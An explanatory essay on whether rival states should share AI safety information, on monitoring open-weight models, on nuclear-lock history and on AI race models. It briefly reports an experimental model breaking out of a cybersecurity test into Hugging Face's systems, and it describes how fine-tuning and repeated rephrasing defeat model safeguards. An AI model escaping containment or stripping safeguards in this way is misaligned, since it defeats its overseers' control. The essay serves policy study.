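# Sharing AI safety information with rival countries and monitoring open-weight models

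## Rival states, safety information and open-weight models

States that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) also share some of its dangers. Criminals can use American or Chinese models to attack banks in either country, and borders would not stop an engineered virus. Each government therefore has to decide what to tell its rival about accidents, tests and safeguards.

Open-weight models complicate the decision. Some companies put their models on the internet for anyone to download, and most of the leading companies that do this are Chinese. Once a model is released this way, nobody can recall or supervise the copies. Governments have begun to monitor these models by regularly measuring their abilities, spread and misuse. This monitoring doesn't track individual users, and mostly couldn't when a model runs on the user's own computer.

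### What a developer can still do after release

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, has about 671 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns a question into an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves that term for models whose makers also release such things as the code and the training data, and most makers of open-weight models do not.

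Every request to a closed model goes through its developer, who can restrict who uses the model and for what, update the filters that block dangerous requests, see how people use the model, and withdraw it as a last resort. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why developers lose almost all of this control once they publish a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can switch off a filter that sits outside the model. Safeguards trained into the model are harder to remove, but enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo them too. Thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove such safeguards are already in circulation.

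Two models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, show how withdrawing a closed model differs from withdrawing an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The company has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. If testers had found the same faults in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have replaced the file with a better one, but every existing copy would have kept working as before.

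Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open models from more than 200 companies and groups, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It replies that thieves can breach closed models, which can also go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Others can also copy some of a closed model's ability by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which Washington and Beijing are now disputing.

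Openness also has practical benefits, sometimes for safety. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, but safety restrictions stopped these from analysing some of the malicious code. The investigators then used a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall (2026) recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

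### Five kinds of safety information

Safety information is knowledge that helps prevent harm from AI. The term covers quite different kinds of knowledge, and a government that would gladly share one kind might never share another.

Incident reports describe cases in which an AI system failed or was misused in a potentially harmful way, such as the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, the United States and China discussed an incident channel, a standing line for one government to quickly tell the other about a serious AI incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security.

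Evaluation results are the findings of structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. In December 2024, for instance, the government institutes now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model.

Evaluation methods are the questions, software and techniques used in such a test. AISI built testing software called Inspect, and an international network of these institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot, a tool from Singapore, in a trial exercise.

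One way to make a model safer is to filter texts on dangerous biology out of its training data, so that it never learns the material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out of a published model. This research agenda has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. Casper and colleagues cite successes in biology but also an attempt on gpt-oss that had no effect, so filtering is not certain to work.

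Finally, details of dangerous capabilities describe what a model can do for an attacker and how. An example would be a list of unrepaired flaws that a model had found in a power grid's control software.

How freely a state can share this information depends largely on how dual-use it is, meaning how far it serves both safety and greater capability or attack. Details of dangerous capabilities are the most dual-use, since they are more or less instructions. Some evaluation methods are nearly as dual-use, though less obviously. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers must get a model's best performance to find the worst it can do, and that the same techniques improve the model for other purposes. Its example is the instruction to "think step by step", which raised models' scores on many tasks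 and which some developers now build into their products. A precise test of skill at making weapons would also give a hostile developer something to train towards. General testing software such as Inspect probably carries no such risk.

Some safeguards are riskier to share with a rival than others. Training on human feedback has made models both safer and more capable, so a state that taught its rival to do it well would give up some of its lead. A filter that removes knowledge of pathogens would help a rival much less. Incident reports and evaluation results are easier to share, because a government can usually state what happened, or how a model scored, without explaining how to repeat it. Bucknall and colleagues list a common definition of an "AI incident" and common rules on who should report what to whom as less risky subjects for cooperation.

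### Why sharing and monitoring belong together

Suppose American testers discover that a closed Chinese model will help plan attacks on hospital networks. The US government can tell the Chinese government, which can tell the developer, and the developer can tighten its filters. Governments can reach the developer of a closed model when they want to. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned at the start of July. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, took the episode as a sign that American AI policy was "still a mess".

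If the Chinese model is open-weight, the developer who receives the same warning can correct the next version but can do nothing about the copies on other people's machines. Nobody can act on behalf of everyone who has the weights. The warning is still useful, but mostly to people other than the developer, such as hospitals, which can repair their networks, and police, who can prepare for the attacks.

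For that to work, somebody has to notice the danger early. A state needs to know which published models matter, what they can do once a user has removed the safeguards, and where they have spread. Tracking their spread is especially hard because no single company sees how an open model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight models and the rules that apply to them in several countries, found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to publish an advanced model. Some therefore want pre-release testing, which a developer must complete before offering or publishing a model. For open-weight models, this is the last point at which a bad result can stop the release.

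Open weights make shared safety findings easier to check. If CAISI reports that a Chinese open-weight model loses its safeguards after a little fine-tuning, Chinese testers can download the same file and repeat the experiment. They don't have to take the Americans' word for it, and neither side has to let inspectors into a laboratory. But they need to know how the Americans ran the test, and when the test involves cyberattacks or biological weapons, the method is often what a government least wants to disclose.

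### The field in late 2026

The debate centres on the United States and China because they build most of the models in question. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a count for 2025 of 59 significant AI models from the United States, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain. The article also puts America's share of the world's computing capacity at an estimated 75 percent. Russia comes up mainly in discussions of the nuclear precedent, while Britain and Singapore matter more for testing models and hosting meetings than for building rival models.

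American companies lead in the most capable models and keep most of those closed, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper, open ones. A directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, supports this strategy by promoting open-weight releases as a way to spread Chinese models and reduce dependence on American ones. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable open-weight models. They trail the best closed models by months, according to most estimates of the capability lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match an ability that a closed one already has.

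Estimates of how widely people use the Chinese models depend on whether one counts downloads or traffic. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face. It also used figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many competing models and counts the traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also covered OpenRouter in its first *State of Open Source AI* report, published in 2026. Hall and UC Today's *Mozilla Report* both relay the relevant numbers from it.

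| What is counted | Chinese share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion (US 723 million, Europe 163 million) | Lambert and Brand |
| New models that people built on an existing open model, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens among the leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | Lambert and Brand |
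| OpenRouter's ten most-used models of any kind, August 2026 | 7 of 10, all open-weight | Hall, from Mozilla |
| Traffic among OpenRouter's ten most-used models, 2026 | over 60% | UC Today, from Mozilla |

None of these figures measures the share of all AI use. Automated systems repeatedly download small models, which inflates download counts. Lambert and Brand found that six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family drew as many downloads in February 2026 as six competing developers combined. Download counts can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it counts as one download. OpenRouter's data excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla estimates that open models from all countries account for roughly a third of real-world AI usage and 4 percent of the revenue, so the Chinese share of all AI use must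 be well below the 60 percent in the table. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) gives a similar figure for all of OpenRouter's traffic, which is a stronger claim than Mozilla's but still covers only one marketplace.

By Lambert and Brand's figures, the Chinese share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in fourteen months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that the customers for Chinese models include American firms. If the American government is worried about a dangerous Chinese open model, it therefore has to consider copies at home as well as abroad.

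At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, called the SI dialogue. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value such talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a reason to attend even if no agreement is expected. Scientists, former officials and companies also meet unofficially, without speaking for their governments, in what is often called Track 2 dialogue.

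### Four positions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, calls for wide cooperation between rivals. It says research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property, and urges countries and companies to agree to share information and do research together.

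Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would share only limited safety information with rival countries while competing with them. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he asks the United States to keep powerful chips from China, but he thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because China has the same interest in preventing them.

President Donald Trump wants the United States to win on AI first and negotiate from a position of strength. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", and argues that more regulation could let China overtake America.

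The signatories of the letter Microsoft published want to keep models open. They would rather give defenders models as capable as the attackers' than restrict publication, and they warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

Hedlin combines these positions. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to American open-weight models and only then negotiate common safety rules with China. He argues that without strong open models of its own, the United States would seem to be using safety as a pretext to cripple Chinese industry.

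Closed developers also stand to gain commercially from closer scrutiny of open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes the charge of regulatory capture made by critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks, that rules justified by safety could entrench the largest companies. The alliance soon appeared to weaken. OpenAI signed the open letter, dated two days after that article, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

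The quarrel depends partly on a factual question, whether broad access to a capable model helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, and they cite software, where many people can find and repair flaws. Amodei suspects it helps attackers more, especially in biology. He argues that a capable model might quickly show someone how to turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas a defence against it would take years to put in place even in the best case. He does not claim to know the answer for any given model, and wants developers to test for it before release.

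## Why a state might make its enemy safer: nuclear locks and models of a race

The United States faced this kind of choice over nuclear weapons long before it did over AI. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have destroyed an American city, so the United States had reason to want the Soviet Union in firm control of its weapons, and it had technology that would help. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks when the United States has shared such technology with rivals and when it has withheld it. AI governance researchers now use his work to think about sharing AI safeguards.

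### A lock inside a warhead

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the circuit that arms the weapon until someone enters the right code. The soldiers who hold the weapon receive the code only with permission to fire. Later American versions used longer codes and shut themselves down after several wrong attempts. Engineers also moved the lock deeper into the warhead, where a thief could not easily wire around it.

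The United States built the first of these locks for its own weapons in Europe. Around 1960 it kept nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded in some places by a single American sentry. Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw such a base on a congressional tour and pressed for a lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs installed on American nuclear weapons held by NATO forces.

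Locks can reduce a military's readiness, because a unit that cannot get the code cannot fire. President Eisenhower had earlier authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded, so that a breakdown in communications would not stop them. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, treat his decision as trading shared safety for military performance, since Eisenhower knew it raised the chance that someone further down the chain would start a war by mistake. A PAL does the opposite, increasing shared safety but reducing readiness, though a good PAL reduces readiness only slightly.

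For the same reason, it was not obvious that the United States should want the Soviets to have good locks. A state that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire.

### What Washington shared and what it withheld

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The speech was intended partly for Soviet officials. McNaughton shared no drawings, but Soviet engineers could now infer that a code lock in the arming circuit was practical. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own design, though it is hard to establish how much the speech influenced this. In 1971 the two governments agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, but neither had to show the other how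 its safeguards worked.

American help went much further after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the danger was that thieves or unpaid staff would take Russian warheads. The United States supplied armoured blankets and protective containers for warheads in transit, and paid for safer railway wagons. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, and a 1994 agreement let them discuss the safety and security of the warheads themselves. Over several years of working together, they learned what they could discuss without revealing warhead designs.

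The United States shared less with China. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos in those years, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science after their political opening in the early 1970s, and soon added nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. Hecker (2026) writes that China was a latecomer in these fields and "eager to learn". But American and Chinese weapons scientists had only a few years of contact in the 1990s, mostly about arms control and the protection of nuclear materials, and the United States did not share its PAL technology. The contact ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Civil cooperation recovered enough for the two countries to open a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026),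 a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, and only experts still meet at the centre.

Washington did not fully trust Pakistan, although the two were partners. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered offering PALs and decided against it, while spending almost $100 million on other help, such as fencing, helicopters and training. Pakistan had built its weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which created a legal obstacle. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

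### Ideas and devices

Ding attributes the pattern to how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes his argument, sharing a complex safety technology requires robust technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

A simple nuclear lock is easier to share than an advanced one because most of what a rival needs to know is that it works. An American official can announce that publicly, and Soviet engineers can then develop their own without meeting an American. An advanced permissive action link (PAL) is built into the warhead, so whoever fits one has to know how that warhead arms. Sharing it means that either the American engineers learn about the rival's weapon or the rival learns about an American one.

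The Soviet case is the best evidence for this explanation. McNaughton spoke in late 1962, which should have been about the worst time to tell Moscow anything if relations between governments decided what was shared. The contrast between Russia and China in the 1990s also fits, since the laboratories with closer contact shared more. But Russia was then weak and fairly cooperative, and its warheads seemed in danger of theft, whereas Washington saw China as a rising power that was spying on the United States. Scientists can build trust only if their governments let them meet, so the trust may partly result from good relations. In the Pakistani case, the law alone might have prevented a transfer even between friendly engineers.

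There are too few cases to cleanly separate the effects of trust among engineers from those of politics among governments. It is easier to defend Ding's narrower point that a state can share only some safeguards with another as ideas, without access in return.

### A race between two teams

The nuclear cases provide little evidence about whether making a rival safer reduces the overall danger. Some researchers have studied this question with mathematical models. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

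The model covers any number of teams, but two are enough to show how it works. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

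A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen its safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
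- It can undercut the leader by reducing its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost s − D, so this option is worth almost s − D.

The follower gains by undercutting the leader if s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e. So a leader that takes more precautions than D/e gives the follower a reason to overtake it. Taking fewer precautions than that gains the leader nothing, because it is already winning. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

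With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With e = 0.5, the leader can choose s = 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent. The follower is then indifferent between standing aside and undercutting, because standing aside is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and undercutting is worth at most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

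In the model, the outcome is worst when the two teams are equally capable (D = 0), because any enmity then drives safety to zero and makes disaster certain. This is hard to believe of real laboratories, and it follows from the assumption that the slightest advantage in score decides the race.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. A high μ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

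| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A team that doesn't even know its own strength can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so it has less reason to make one.

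The comparison between the last two columns matters more for governments, which usually know something about their own programmes. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, which is rare if μ is high. When both teams know everything, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close in capability, even if both are strong, which happens more often. In the third row, however, openness is safer than secrecy, because when enmity is moderate and skill matters less, teams that can see a clear gap between them may stop competing so hard.

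This matters for sharing evaluation results, which can show a rival how far behind it is. An incident report usually reveals less about the gap, and a description of a safeguard may reveal nothing about it.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but adds luck. A number called decisiveness, m, determines how much a higher score improves a team's chance of winning. That chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is the team's score minus its rival's. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m = 2 and 99 percent of the time if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

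Luck makes close races less dangerous. When luck matters more, a follower that gives up some safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, so it has less reason to undercut the leader on safety, and the leader has less reason to guard against this. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in research and high near the end, when everyone can see what remains to be done.

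They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They illustrate the danger of openness with the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Eisenhower had not been hurrying the American satellite programme, but he made it a priority after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957.

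These examples show that both effects are possible, but not which is more common. The missile example also fits the model poorly, because the United States responded mainly by building more of a weapon it already knew how to make, while the model is about states that cut precautions to be first with a new one. Nobody has a way to measure m, as Emery-Xu and colleagues more or less concede. Leaders' beliefs about it may matter most. President Trump's remark that the nation that leads on AI "wins" describes a highly decisive race, and a government that shared this view would have more reason to cut precautions when it learned that a rival was close.

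In both models each team chooses its safety level only once, so neither team can punish the other for cheating or reward it for holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high they can hold each other to a safe pace, because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. Hidden progress weakens this cooperation, since a firm that can work in secret for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

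So knowing about a rival's progress, which makes teams rush in *Racing to the Precipice*, keeps the firms restrained here because they have time to act on it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a state has more reason to tell a rival about its progress when the two sides have something like an agreement to protect.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they added to the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

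The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make players more careful, but players facing 60 percent and 90 percent behaved the same. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the round before. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment is weak evidence about shared disasters. Still, it somewhat supports the idea that racers respond to each other more than to the size of the risk.

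### Making safety cheaper

Knowledge of a safeguard affects the race differently from knowledge of a rival's strength. In the original model, each unit of safety reduces a team's performance by one unit. Armstrong and colleagues don't vary that loss, but their derivation still works if it changes. Suppose a new technique reduces the loss to k per unit of safety, so that a team's score is c − ks. The same steps then give s = D/(ke). With D = 0.3 and e = 1, a technique that halves the loss (k = 0.5) raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and reduces the chance of disaster from 70 percent to 40 percent. Halving the enmity, e, would have the same effect but would probably be harder.

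In this model, the leader gains no safety by giving the technique to the follower, because the follower never builds anything and so its precautions protect nobody. With e = 1, the leader ends up at 0.6 whether or not the follower has the technique. With lower enmity, keeping the technique to itself never makes the leader less safe and can make it safer. A follower with the technique can overtake at less risk to itself, which makes overtaking more tempting.

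The case for sharing depends on both sides using the technology, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons and the United States and China already do with AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model this case, treating overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. If the two count equally, and the winner is at 0.6 and the loser at 0.2, overall safety is 0.4. A technique that raised the loser to 0.6 would raise overall safety to 0.6, assuming the winner changed nothing. They also find that races become more dangerous as the loser's safety is given more weight, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to leave safety to the other.

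Sharing dual-use techniques is harder to justify, because it also shrinks the lead. Suppose the leader already has a technique that lowers the price of safety to 0.8, and sharing it would cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.2. With e = 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.375 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster would rise from about 63 percent to 75 percent. Teaching a rival to train models well on human feedback raises this worry, so the next step for a government is to ask which areas of safety research help capability least.

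The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, has built an online tool for exploring such trade-offs, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. The tool starts from a hopeful case in which researchers find a way to make many AI systems safe with little loss of performance and tell every relevant company and government. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* argues that even then, technical safety research alone may not be enough.

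### When a safer technology tempts states to use it

People take more risks when they feel safer, a habit called risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Stafford and colleagues show how risk compensation could cancel out a gain in safety between rival states.

In the model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger, which gives states a reason to wait. A disaster reduces each side's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e.

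In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance, both states deploy only the weaker version, and only if the follower catches up. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage.

If safety researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 21 percent to 16 percent, states that would have accepted at most a 5 percent risk on each attempt now accept 16 percent, so a disaster becomes more likely. Further improvements do help, because the states are already building the most powerful version and can't respond by taking a bolder option.

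A more hostile state tolerates more danger before it holds back its most powerful systems. It is more likely to be deploying them already, so a safeguard is more likely to reduce the total risk. Sharing a modest safety improvement can therefore make more sense with a bitter enemy than with a mild competitor.

The thresholds of 17 and 20 percent come from numbers that Stafford and colleagues chose for the example, not from measurements of any real technology. They also study the safest way each race could go, so a real race could turn out worse. The sudden jumps occur because states choose among a few distinct versions. That seems realistic for a yes-or-no decision, such as their example of whether to field a weapon that fires without human approval, but less so for a company that can release a model to a few customers first and watch what happens.

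They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a result until it makes a powerful weapon much safer, and sometimes work on making a weaker version safe instead, so that states prefer it. They don't conclude that states should keep safety research to themselves. For AI, this is a reason for some caution about a partial safeguard that makes a government or company confident enough to release something it would otherwise have held back. A safeguard for models already in wide use is less likely to backfire this way.

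Stafford and colleagues also disagree with *Racing to the Precipice* about who is dangerous. In the older model, a bigger lead is always safer. In theirs, a hostile follower that is still capable enough to have a chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger may fall. The results differ because the newer model allows a state to win from behind and to wait until it knows more. Both assumptions seem closer to how states compete than a single contest that the higher score always wins, although Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their model as general advice to help laggards.

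A leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agree not to acquire the weapons. In the model, under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the pact, so it needs no outside enforcer.

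### Where software differs from warheads

A PAL protects a weapon that stays with its owner, who also keeps the code. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A similar lock could work for a closed model, but users of an open-weight model could remove it from their own copies.

Sharing software can also give away more than sharing a hardware design, because the copy itself can be used. A rival that steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon, as Stafford and colleagues point out, while one that steals the plans of a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium and a factory. Some AI safety tools carry a similar risk. The design of a PAL does not give a rival a warhead, but a set of working cyberattacks used to test a model could be turned on a real target the same day.

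Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology also applies less well to AI, because engineers can share complex software across a border without meeting, as they would have to do with complex hardware. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is far more complicated than an early PAL, yet a Chinese laboratory can download it. Engineers do need close contact to fit a safeguard to a particular closed model, since they may need its weights or training data, which companies guard much as weapons laboratories guard a design.

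McNaughton could describe the PAL in public because the lock's security depended on a secret code, so hearing his speech would not have helped a thief much. Many AI safeguards have no such code. An attacker who gets a copy of a filter can privately test thousands of phrasings until one gets through. A government may therefore be willing to show a safeguard to a rival government but not to publish it, even though publication is the easiest way to share and requires the least trust.

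The recipient also has reasons to be suspicious, as Pakistan did. Chinese engineers can read the source code of an American testing tool and look for anything hidden in it. A safety filter that is itself a trained model would be harder to check, because nobody can yet interpret a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

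## Which AI safety research rivals can share

In the race models, a leading state risks less by sharing a safety technique that adds little to performance. Identifying such techniques requires examining the research itself, as a group of 22 people did in 2025. Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum led the group, which included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from the think tanks RAND and the Carnegie Endowment.

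They chose four areas of safety research in which states already cooperated or experts wanted them to, and rated each area on four risks. The ratings are judgements backed by examples, not measurements. They left the benefits of cooperation to later work, so a low rating means only that an area is fairly safe to share. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, and Chinese researchers might have given more weight to other risks, such as relying on American chips.

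### Four risks

Researchers who work with foreign partners often have to check whether those partners are on sanctions lists and whether export rules cover the technology. Bucknall and colleagues think these checks depend too little on how a particular technology works.

One risk is that safety research makes AI more capable everywhere. Suppose American and Chinese laboratories jointly develop and publish a way for models to catch their own errors. It would make models more truthful, but also better at writing malicious code. A state might object because it wanted the improvement for itself, or because it thought nobody should have it.

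*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety tests with their general ability and found that around half of the tests closely tracked ability. More capable models tended to be more truthful, for example, but bias had little to do with ability. On tests of flattery and weapons knowledge, more capable models tended to be less safe. These are correlations across models, so they don't prove that a particular safety technique would raise ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models' knowledge of hazardous biology and their tendency to refuse harmful requests may be independent. If so, a state could help a rival train its models to refuse such requests without making them better at biology.

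Cooperation can also help the rival more than the country that shares. For example, an American team might show Chinese testers the prompts and tools it used to get a model to find software flaws. The Americans already had the method, so only the Chinese would gain.

Joint work can expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate what an AI-assisted attack would do to a power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak. An American team studying this with Chinese colleagues would almost certainly have to reveal those weak points to them.

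Finally, cooperation can give a partner a chance to do harm. If engineers from both countries write software to check compliance with an agreement, one side could hide a flaw in the software and use it to cheat later. A partner could also use a shared computing centre to develop a cyberweapon.

### How the areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rate the areas as follows:

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
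|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier places to start, but they don't advise against cooperating on the other two.

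Verification methods are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. They carry little risk of spreading capability because the two sides can agree in advance what to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification methods pose a greater risk to secrets, because an inspector who comes to count the chips in a data centre may also see its security systems. The two sides could guard against hidden flaws in their verification tools by developing them in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

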